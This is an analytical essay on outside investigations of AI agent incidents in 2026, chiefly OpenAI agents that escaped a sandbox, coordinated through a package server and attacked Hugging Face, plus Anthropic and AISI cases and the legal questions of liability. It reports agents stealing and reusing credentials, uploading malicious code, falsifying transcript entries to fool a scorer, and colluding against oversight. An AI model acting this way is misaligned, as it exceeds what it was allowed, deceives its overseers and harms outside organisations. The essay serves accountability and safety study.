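The table's rows add up to 101, although the sample had 100 messages. In the text, the investigators count 93 messages with a known action, six with only a known agent, and one with neither, for a total of 100. The table may count one message twice. A footnote describes a message that would fit two of the rows because an automatic script sent it hours after the agent's transcript ended. The discrepancy makes no real difference to the result.

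According to the figures in the text, the investigators traced 99 of the 100 messages to an agent in their set. If agents in the set wrote a share s of all such messages on the board, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at most one message from outside the set is s¹⁰⁰ + 100 × s⁹⁹ × (1 − s). That chance drops to 5% when s is about 95.3%, so the sample shows, with 95% confidence, that agents in the set wrote more than about 95% of the messages. The investigators' figure of "well over 95%" is a fair best estimate but slightly stronger than the sample supports.

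Even tracing all 100 messages to the set would have shown only that the true share was above about 97%. If the share were 97%, all 100 would still come from inside the set about one time in 20, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. To raise that limit to 99%, the investigators would have needed about 300 messages without a single failure.

Matching the exact action is a stricter test, because a transcript can belong to the right agent and still lack the relevant part. With 93 of 100 matched, the same calculation gives a lower limit of about 87%. The investigators estimated that their transcripts contain "a bit over 90%" of board activity. A separate estimate, based on how often resets erased an agent's recent history, suggested that resets alone had removed 3–4%.

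This is good coverage for a week in which agents were trying to tamper with the records. But the check measures coverage of messages rather than agents. An agent that posted five of the 63,000 messages had less than a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, so some agents that posted little could be missing without affecting the result. The check also covers only one message board. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the package server, which the investigators found plausible but didn't examine carefully. Agents had also passed files to one another through outside services, including Hugging Face.

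The investigators could not test some of OpenAI's claims in the same way. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI also attested that it had erased the earlier bulletin board messages when it replaced the package server on 6 July, and that nothing critical to the incident had happened on the board between 26 June and that date. In the one transcript the investigators saw from that period, an agent discovers that others are already using the server as a bulletin board to help one another. So the collaboration was under way before the week they studied, and they had almost no evidence of how it began.

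### Falsified entries and a locked model

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They argued that agents able to hide a large falsification would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and the investigators saw none. That argument seems right, though it isn't proof. The automated search that found the 96 transcripts missed cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that started the message board, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

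The agents' chain of thought makes this problem much less serious. The investigators searched for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. When agents discussed falsifying their transcripts, they always aimed to trick the scorer, not people. Investigators could therefore compare what an agent appeared to do with what it was thinking at the time. The false entries would have been much harder to spot from a record of the actions alone.

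The investigators also couldn't run the model that had done most of the damage. About 95% of the agents in the attack used OpenAI's internal prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The precaution was understandable, but it meant the investigators couldn't restart the model partway through a run, as Anthropic later did with its own models. Greenblatt and his colleagues had to rely on what the agents had written.

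The outside investigators couldn't test whether a clearer instruction would have stopped the agents, or whether the reasons the agents gave were what drove their actions. Anthropic backed away from claims based on the chain of thought, which is a reason for caution here too, even though the agents at OpenAI left far more reasoning to read. OpenAI encrypted the model and, judging by its statement, did not delete it, so someone may still be able to run those experiments.

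### Analysis by a model that took part

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million, one person reading full time would have needed about 30 years. A model could process that much text in under four minutes at the final rate limit. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the released OpenAI model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers.

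These analysis agents ran 12 searches across the full set, each for one kind of behaviour. The figure of roughly 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. Another search, for agents that tried to warn a human about what was going on, found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did it. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators say they didn't have time to read and use much of the final results for three of the searches.

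The analysis agents made some ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt complains that the output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which, as Semafor points out, was the attackers'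 own message board.

The main findings of misconduct are fairly reliable, because a lenient analyst is unlikely to invent a break-in and Hugging Face's own logs confirm this one. Findings that something was rare or absent are weaker, because a lenient analyst could get them wrong. For example, the investigators report that agents seldom seemed interested in deceiving humans, but they acknowledge that their searches can't rule out stronger examples.

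The investigators also considered whether Sol had lied to them. They found no case of it, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. In a thread on X archived by The Code, one of them wrote that they had no strong reason to expect the models to sabotage the inquiry. That is probably correct, since the known errors look like poor judgement rather than a cover-up. But copies of Sol had just helped other agents do things they knew people didn't want, so it was awkward to have to trust Sol. It would have been useful to have another developer's model read the transcripts too, if OpenAI had been willing to let them pass through a competitor's system.

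In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) describes the investigators' dependence on AI as a paradox that may come with investigating powerful systems. The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but no human could have covered this much material in six days.

### The case against calling it independent

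The policy researcher Peter Wildeford argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. According to Nolan, he compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is gone and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

The comparison is partly right. OpenAI had erased the earlier message board and locked away the main model. But it erased the board as a security measure before the attack began, and the investigators eventually got nearly all the relevant transcripts from the week they were studying, so more evidence survived than the comparison suggests. The shortage of time is harder to dispute. The original plan was for two days, and a report written then would have relied on a small, hand-picked part of the evidence.

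David Krueger, who researches responsible AI at the University of Montreal and the institute Mila, objected more generally that groups like METR need developers to let them in again, so they have to consider how much scrutiny a developer will tolerate. "Their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion," he told Nolan. He wanted dozens of people with no relationship to the company, working for as long as they needed. In the same weeks, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI for the separate review of its monitoring that The Straits Times reported. A hostile report on the attack could have made that review more difficult. Krueger's objection would apply even if OpenAI made no such threat, and nothing suggests that it did.

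Politicians and journalists focused on the investigation's scope. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned" about it. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) described the new details of the attack as scary and the limits of the investigation as "terrifying".

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who study how a model behaved rather than what managers decided may end up preparing the company's defence. The paper also discusses the official inquiries into the incident, but its objection applies to METR and Redwood's seven questions, six of which concern the agents and one the benchmark. None covers why OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue in June, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI disclosed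 some of this itself, but the investigators had no mandate to check it.

Together these objections make a strong case. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, selected the data, supplied the analysis tools and commented on the drafts. It could also decide whom to invite after the next incident. Some critics concluded that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they realised that the agents had started collaborating before the dates OpenAI had set.

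### The investigators' reply

Greenblatt and his colleagues concede much of this. They called their investigation "brief" and their answers "preliminary", and described the exclusions and the weaknesses of their data at length. But they argue that outsiders learn a great deal by arriving early, and OpenAI was still investigating when they arrived. Nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth during a busy period, and the company gave them more data during the first and third visits. They said the exercise set an excellent precedent.

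The results give this defence some support. If the investigators had walked away, the public would have had OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's logs, but no outside reading of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also let the investigators publish an account of the agents' motive that contradicted its own first explanation. The investigators used a sample of 100 messages to show OpenAI how incomplete the first set of transcripts was, and then obtained the larger set. They couldn't have done that if they had refused the original terms.

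Withdrawing would have made sense if OpenAI had refused to provide more data or had cut the limitations from the report, but it did neither. Still, the investigators couldn't have known on 29 July that OpenAI would invite them back twice, which the original plan didn't require.

Greenblatt and his colleagues write in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew while drafting that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

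This is close to what Krueger said, and it comes from people in a position to know. It gives little reason to doubt the counts of agents and messages, because the report describes the methods behind them in detail. There is more reason to doubt the tone and emphasis, because only OpenAI and the investigators have seen the earlier drafts. Readers should probably be most skeptical of the praise for OpenAI's openness, since that praise is the part most likely to encourage another developer to invite investigators in.

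## What access does an investigator need, and how can it be secured?

After an agent incident, an investigator has to establish what the agents did, why they did it, how far the effects spread and whether the developer's fix works. In their OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood Research had good evidence of what the agents did during one week of tests, but much less on the other questions. The developer holds most, but not all, of what an investigator needs.

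| To establish | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Complete transcripts, preserved server and network logs, the agents' instructions | Developer or evaluator |
| How far it spread | Transcripts from other runs and dates, victims' logs, traces on outside services | Developer, evaluator, victims, service providers |
| Why the agents did it | Raw chain of thought, the model itself, training records, staff who are free to speak | Mostly the developer |
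| Whether the fix works | The changed model and safeguards, and a way to rerun the incident | Developer |

### Saving the evidence and searching widely enough

Evidence of an agent incident can disappear quickly, because agents tamper with it and people delete it while cleaning up. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left on the site. OpenAI saved copies of the files its agents had stored with another service before removing them. Malicious code has to be removed, so an investigator needs someone to have saved a copy, ideally with the upload times.

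It can be hard to tell what a developer has kept. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff took the compromised package server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. Yet OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had erased the agents' earlier messages when it replaced the server the next day. Both statements could be true if the preserved storage didn't include those messages. An investigator with access to the storage could check whether it did, and might learn how the agents began working together.

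Investigators also need complete transcripts. The seven Anthropic runs in which a model broke into outside systems each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an excerpt could easily leave out the moment a model doubted what it was doing.

An investigation that ends with the last known attack may also end too early. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. The period that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood had ended on 13 July. In its own case, AISI is also reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

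Stolen credentials can spread the damage to people uninvolved in the test. A security firm writing in SC Media found that OpenAI's agents had left stolen credentials in public repositories on Hugging Face. One gave access to a cloud account and worked for three or four hours after the agents posted it. Another, for a database, had no expiry date. The firm reported the credentials to the affected party, but anyone could have copied them before then. Only download records, if someone kept them, could show whether that happened.

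### Explaining the behaviour and testing the fix

A harmful action doesn't prove that a model has harmful aims. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses this point to argue for model forensics, its term for studying why a model did something alarming. It adds that closer study has mostly found benign explanations. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the company's first explanation was lenient and its longer investigation reached a harsher one. In both situations, the record of actions wasn't enough to show why the model acted as it did.

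Most of the methods Anthropic used in that investigation required the model itself. An outsider with only transcripts can read the chain of thought, but can't restart a run, question the model afterwards or examine its internal activity. Restarting runs was the most useful method. Questioning was less reliable, because Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when staff told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An outside investigator who questions a model should expect the same problem. Examining internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

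Training records might show where a behaviour came from. Anthropic searched its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the source of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident, and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it. An outside investigator would need the same records to check this finding.

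Staff can tell an investigator which records to ask for. One OpenAI researcher told METR and Redwood that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many agents took orders from a message board. The investigators couldn't establish this from their transcripts, and they couldn't pursue it further because their agreement didn't cover training. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as theirs, confirmed that the company had trained the prototype for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

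Employees may be less open if their employer chooses who is interviewed or listens in. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

A change in a model's behavior is much harder to verify than a software patch. OpenAI worked with JFrog, which makes the package server's software, to reproduce the flaws and test the patches. Another security team with the software could repeat that work. Anthropic reports that, of its production models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 show the least biased reasoning on a new test that it kept out of training. But Anthropic both trained the models and wrote the test, so an outside investigator would need access to the new models and the freedom to write a different test.

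### Comparing records from different parties

A comparison of records linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them. It suggested either a hosted model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or an open-weight model without restrictions, but both guesses were wrong. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't realised that they recorded this attack.

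On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own incident response. This match was suggestive but fairly weak evidence, since two intruders can steal the same credentials. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. All three matches together would be very hard to explain as coincidence.

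Traces elsewhere then filled out the account. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. It matched the logged actions against its own platform's logs, according to the timeline Schneier quotes. The firm writing in SC Media found two of the agents' public repositories and retrieved 510 of the 544 items in them without help from either company. The upload times cover 8 hours and 36 minutes, or about 8% of the attack as Hugging Face dated it. A sample that small can confirm parts of the account but not that it is complete.

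Hugging Face says it cut the agents off on 13 July, and Greenblatt and his colleagues saw in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access at that time. The sources disagree about motive. The security firm agreed with Hugging Face that the agents wanted the test's solutions, though it noted that the recovered tools went far beyond that aim and looked like those of an attacker with much broader goals. Only the agents' chain of thought suggested that they were targeting the scorer instead.

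An investigator can't determine what an agent intended from logged actions alone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services used a setting that only simulates the result. He took this as a sign of caution, but an intruder might use the same setting to check quietly what stolen credentials allow.

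Two accounts can also agree because one is based on the other. In its timeline, Hugging Face took its description of how the agents left the sandbox from OpenAI's blog post, so the two companies' accounts count as one source on that point.

In a dispute, each party's records have different gaps. A developer's transcripts may be incomplete, or agents may have falsified them, and a victim's logs cover only what reached its systems. The parties also have different interests. A developer would probably like the incident to look small, while a victim may prefer the attacker to look formidable.

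Some victims have no account of their own to compare. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed a break-in, and by then their logs may have expired. In the Opus 4.7 case, the company's backups, if it kept any, could show which records the model deleted.

Better comparison of records would have helped at OpenAI too. Hugging Face's logs could have established many of the times that METR and Redwood had to estimate, but the logs were not among the investigators' main sources.

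### METR's agreements with Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four incidents, announced in September, is broader than OpenAI's was. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, which is encouraging, but Anthropic can still refuse an extension.

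Anthropic's summary of the terms doesn't cover whether METR can restart the models or read the training records. METR could add the most to what is known about the January incident, since Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of it when announcing the agreement.

AISI, which helps fund METR, also intends to have it review the July incident. The two were still working out the review's scope when AISI disclosed the incident. AISI can supply transcripts and explain why it left the network open, but it doesn't own the models, so METR would probably need help from Anthropic and OpenAI to rerun them.

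Neither review seems to have been published yet. METR's list of updates included nothing on either as of 23 November, but the list also omits METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so this isn't conclusive. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research was a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. If the eight weeks began when METR and Anthropic signed, they ended by 25 November. The two have probably extended the work or moved on to drafting.

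Two of METR's other reviews at Anthropic are useful comparisons. For one, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For the other, the study of research speed, METR had data from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

| Agreement | Scope | Time | Data | Staff | Publication |
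|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Seven questions about one attack | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board; no use of the main model | Nine researchers spoke in some depth | Report in August; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic: four incidents | All four incidents | Eight weeks, extendable | Wide-ranging, including transcripts from outside the incident period | May share confidential information | No report found by 23 November |
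| AISI: July incident | Under discussion when AISI disclosed the incident | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | No report found by 23 November |
| Anthropic: sabotage risk report | The company's case about one model | About a month from the company's report to METR's review | Unredacted report and other materials | Not stated | Review in March, with an appendix on the process |
| Anthropic: research speed | Whether research is accelerating, and why | 11 weeks of data | Internal data on research and development | Interviews | Report in November, heavily redacted |

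### Trade secrets, leaks, privacy and security

Developers have some good reasons for limiting access. Trade secrets are the hardest case because the same fact can matter to both a competitor and an investigator. A person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. For example, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed details of how it had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack. An investigator looking for the cause of the behaviour would want those details.

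As Brundage and colleagues point out, companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, so secrecy is a better reason to control access than to refuse it. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the auditing team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and providing AI-written summaries of anything too sensitive to share. Such summaries seem risky in an incident investigation, given how leniently OpenAI's model described the attackers to METR and Redwood.

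A developer may also worry that an evaluator who works with its rivals will reveal its confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its output. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows whose model it is. Staff also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because a rival could work out by elimination what it does have access to. These rules protect developers, but they also limit what the public can learn. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, so the people best placed to know which company is careless usually can't say so.

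Recent attacks on METR support the security objection. In May 2026 attackers began a sustained campaign, using agents to probe METR's public systems and trying to trick staff into revealing their passwords. METR (2026) thinks they were after money and may have wanted access to the leading models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Still, an investigator who takes away a thousand transcripts of successful hacking becomes a more attractive target.

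Keeping the work on the developer's devices reduces that risk. OpenAI did this in its monitoring pilot, and Anthropic has given METR's embedded staff company laptops. But the developer may then be able to see which files an investigator opens. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor checked that its security controls were suitably designed at a particular date. This should reassure developers about their data, but outside organisations can't learn from it whether METR's sandboxes can contain an agent.

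Privacy protects victims as well as customers, since transcripts of a break-in may contain whatever the agent stole. Hugging Face analysed its attack log with an open-weight model on its own servers, so the credentials in the log never left them. METR and Redwood might have done something similar by running an open-weight model on OpenAI's machines. The data would have stayed there, and the investigators would have relied less heavily on Sol, which took part in the attack. The open-weight model might have been less capable, but they could have used it to check a sample of Sol's work.

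A list of permitted grounds for redaction limits what a developer can remove from a finished report. According to UA.News, the grounds in Anthropic's agreement with METR's embedded team include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If the full list is that narrow, it wouldn't have allowed most of Anthropic's cuts to the study of research speed, which the company defended partly for commercial reasons.

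A redaction statement warns readers only about cuts that the investigator considers important. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR accepted the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims, and it neither qualified its statement nor marked the cuts. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, partly to stay on good terms with the companies. An unqualified statement therefore means that the investigator still stands by the conclusions, but readers may have less evidence for them than the investigator had.

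Sometimes the developer can publish the evidence. Anthropic has released the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of the model's reasoning. The transcript covers only one of seven runs, but it gives outsiders more evidence than another summary would.

### Consent and compulsion

All these agreements depend on the developer's or evaluator's consent, which has practical advantages. At OpenAI, researchers explained how they had put the data together, and the company supplied more when the first set was inadequate. A company under a legal order may instead hand over only what the order lists and have its lawyers answer questions. But a developer with something serious to hide can refuse consent, or agree only to a narrow review and end it on schedule.

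The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers that don't require consent. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation that the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. A provider is the company that puts the model on the market. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

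If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The AI Office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

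These powers could fill some of the gaps in METR's and Redwood's access. The Commission might be able to demand training records and transcripts from outside the agreed dates, and it could evaluate the model itself. But neither article mentions interviews with staff. Both apply to providers, so the Commission couldn't use them to get records from a victim, a testing firm such as Irregular, or a state institute such as AISI.

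The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that this covers the prototype responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack, because the company never intended to release it. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Article 92 requires the experts to be independent of every AI provider. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its free use of their models might raise doubts about its independence. The AI Office already has a contract with METR, so it evidently doesn't think this free use rules METR out of all work.

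No US federal agency appears to have an equivalent power to demand access to an AI model. President Trump's administration has encouraged developers to police themselves, ETV Bharat reports, and the White House accord on outside evaluators is voluntary. In 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that developers of the most advanced models report regularly to the government, including on their safety tests. The proposal depended on an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

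California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the law doesn't give officials a right to examine the model.

US authorities have general powers to investigate. Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses, and so can a grand jury in a criminal case. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions, as it did in September 2025 when it asked OpenAI and six other companies about companion chatbots. With a subpoena, investigators could obtain internal messages about why OpenAI let its June run continue, and sworn testimony from the people who decided. They would find it harder to get permission to restart the prototype and test what would have stopped it, because these powers were written for documents and witnesses.

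## Who is responsible when a test harms an outside organisation?

Sworn testimony could show who made which decision during a test, but it wouldn't settle who has to pay the organisation that the agents broke into. Irregular's tests show the difficulty, because two companies ran each test together and neither knew that the network was open.

### One test, two companies

Anthropic supplied the model, ran it without cyber safeguards and wrote the prompt telling it that it had no internet access. Irregular supplied the machines and the scenario, including the fictional company's name. Anthropic calls the cause a misunderstanding but doesn't explain what each side had thought. The misunderstanding may have arisen partly because Irregular sometimes wants agents online. In CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the firm argues that controlled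 internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations". An open connection may have looked normal to Irregular's staff, while Anthropic, which runs most of its hacking tests offline, assumed this one was too.

| What went wrong | Who controlled it | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The machines could reach the internet | Irregular, though Anthropic could have asked for proof that they couldn't | Trying every route out before the first run |
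| The fictional company had a real namesake | Irregular | A more thorough version of the name check it already made |
| The prompt set no limits on where to look | Anthropic | A list of permitted targets |
| The model had no cyber safeguards | Anthropic | Little, if the test was to measure hacking ability |
| Nobody spotted the break-ins for months | Both | Live monitoring, or a closer reading of the logs |

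Irregular seems more at fault for the connection and the name, since it controlled both. But Anthropic removed one protection because it was relying on another, so it had a strong reason to check that the other one worked. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible for an engineering review, but it doesn't determine how a court should divide the damages. Irregular wrote that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, and a victim's lawyer could cite that statement to argue that the harm was preventable.

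Both companies could have foreseen the attack on the namesake. Irregular checks its fictional names because a real company might share one. It is harder to say whether they could have foreseen the harm from the malicious package, which hit a security company that the model wasn't targeting and the two firms hadn't anticipated. But a document in the scenario told the fictional company's staff to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, and an agent on an open network could publish one under that name. Courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

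### Hacking laws and intent

Hacking laws mostly punish people who mean to break in. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. An AI agent can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor has to prove that a person or company intended the unauthorised access.

In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack on purpose, it would likely have committed a criminal violation of the Act. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack. A prosecutor could point to the warnings that staff had seen since May and to the restart on 7 July, but those facts suggest recklessness rather than intent. The Act covers reckless damage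 only when the access itself was intentional.

The same Act lets victims sue, normally if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. They still have to prove that the access was intentional, and they can't use the Act to sue over negligently designed software. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires the person responsible to know that the access is unauthorised, and AISI's staff learned what their agents had done only afterwards.

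### Negligence, contract and indemnity

Negligence is probably the better claim for most victims because it doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. If California law governed the case, this would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI as developers and to Irregular as a user. They could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

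The victim might be partly to blame. The Claude models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, and OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. California courts reduce a victim's compensation by its share of the fault, but they would probably be reluctant to reduce it much for a company that did not know anyone was testing hacking agents near it.

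The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost income because of a large gas leak nearby. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and hire specialists, and one of Anthropic's models deleted a company's records. Courts have not settled whether data and compromised servers count as damaged property, and the answer could decide these cases. A victim could also argue that running hacking agents is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, which would make the operator liable even if it was careful. Accepting that argument would extend existing case law considerably.

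If Anthropic and Irregular were both negligent, a victim in California could generally recover its whole financial loss from either one. The company that paid could then seek the other's share from it. The victim wouldn't first have to work out how the misunderstanding happened. It would probably sue Anthropic, which has more money.

The contract between the two companies matters at that later stage because it may contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Neither company's public account covers this. Meta blamed Irregular's configuration for its own case. That might help Meta recover money from Irregular, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim by the company that Meta's model broke into. An indemnity from a startup is worth only what the startup or its insurer can pay, and insurance may not be enough for the largest losses. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's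 *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

Most victims had no contract with anyone involved. GitHub and PyPI are possible exceptions, because agents opened accounts there and presumably accepted the sites' terms. Most US states have a law that lets software form a contract without a person reviewing its actions. A site could therefore argue that the evaluator agreed to its terms and broke them, although the evaluator would reply that it never authorised the agent to sign up for anything.

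### Claims against a state institute

AISI is part of a UK government department, and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for the negligence of its staff. A claimant would have useful evidence. AISI has admitted that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

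But negligence requires damage, and AISI knows of none. The maintainer who refused the malicious code lost some time and had to deal with invented people, but a court would be unlikely to award anything for that. The claim would be much stronger if the maintainer had accepted the code.

An American victim would do better to sue AISI in London than in the US. Foreign governments are generally immune in US courts, and the exception for wrongful acts is narrow. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed an American's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. AISI's staff presumably set up the test in the UK, so a claim against AISI could fail for the same reason. The victim could sue Anthropic or OpenAI instead, but the developers would have a good argument that AISI was at fault, because it chose the network settings and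 the instructions.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither law requires proof that OpenAI meant its agents to attack anyone.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. He also alleges that it broke its internal policies. To prove the deception, the state need only show that the statements were likely to mislead people.

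A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. California courts have applied nuisance law very broadly before, holding paint makers responsible in 2017 for promoting lead paint decades earlier. But lead paint was still on the walls of people's homes, while the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so the state has to show a continuing danger.

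The complaint's main evidence is OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Losing control of an agent doesn't mean that it attacked anyone, so the number doesn't show how many attacks there were. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI thwarted the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the state sued partly because it couldn't find out what happened in these incidents.

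Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents and two named defendants would come to $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face logged were a violation, the total would be about $88 million. An order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty.

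None of this would do much to compensate Hugging Face. Civil penalties go to the government, and restitution under the Unfair Competition Law returns what a defendant took from someone. OpenAI didn't receive the money Hugging Face spent on repairs, so restitution wouldn't cover those costs.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found. He also said, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. His first point is true but only partly helps OpenAI, because US courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, for example, a judge found tugboats unseaworthy because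 they lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried them. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

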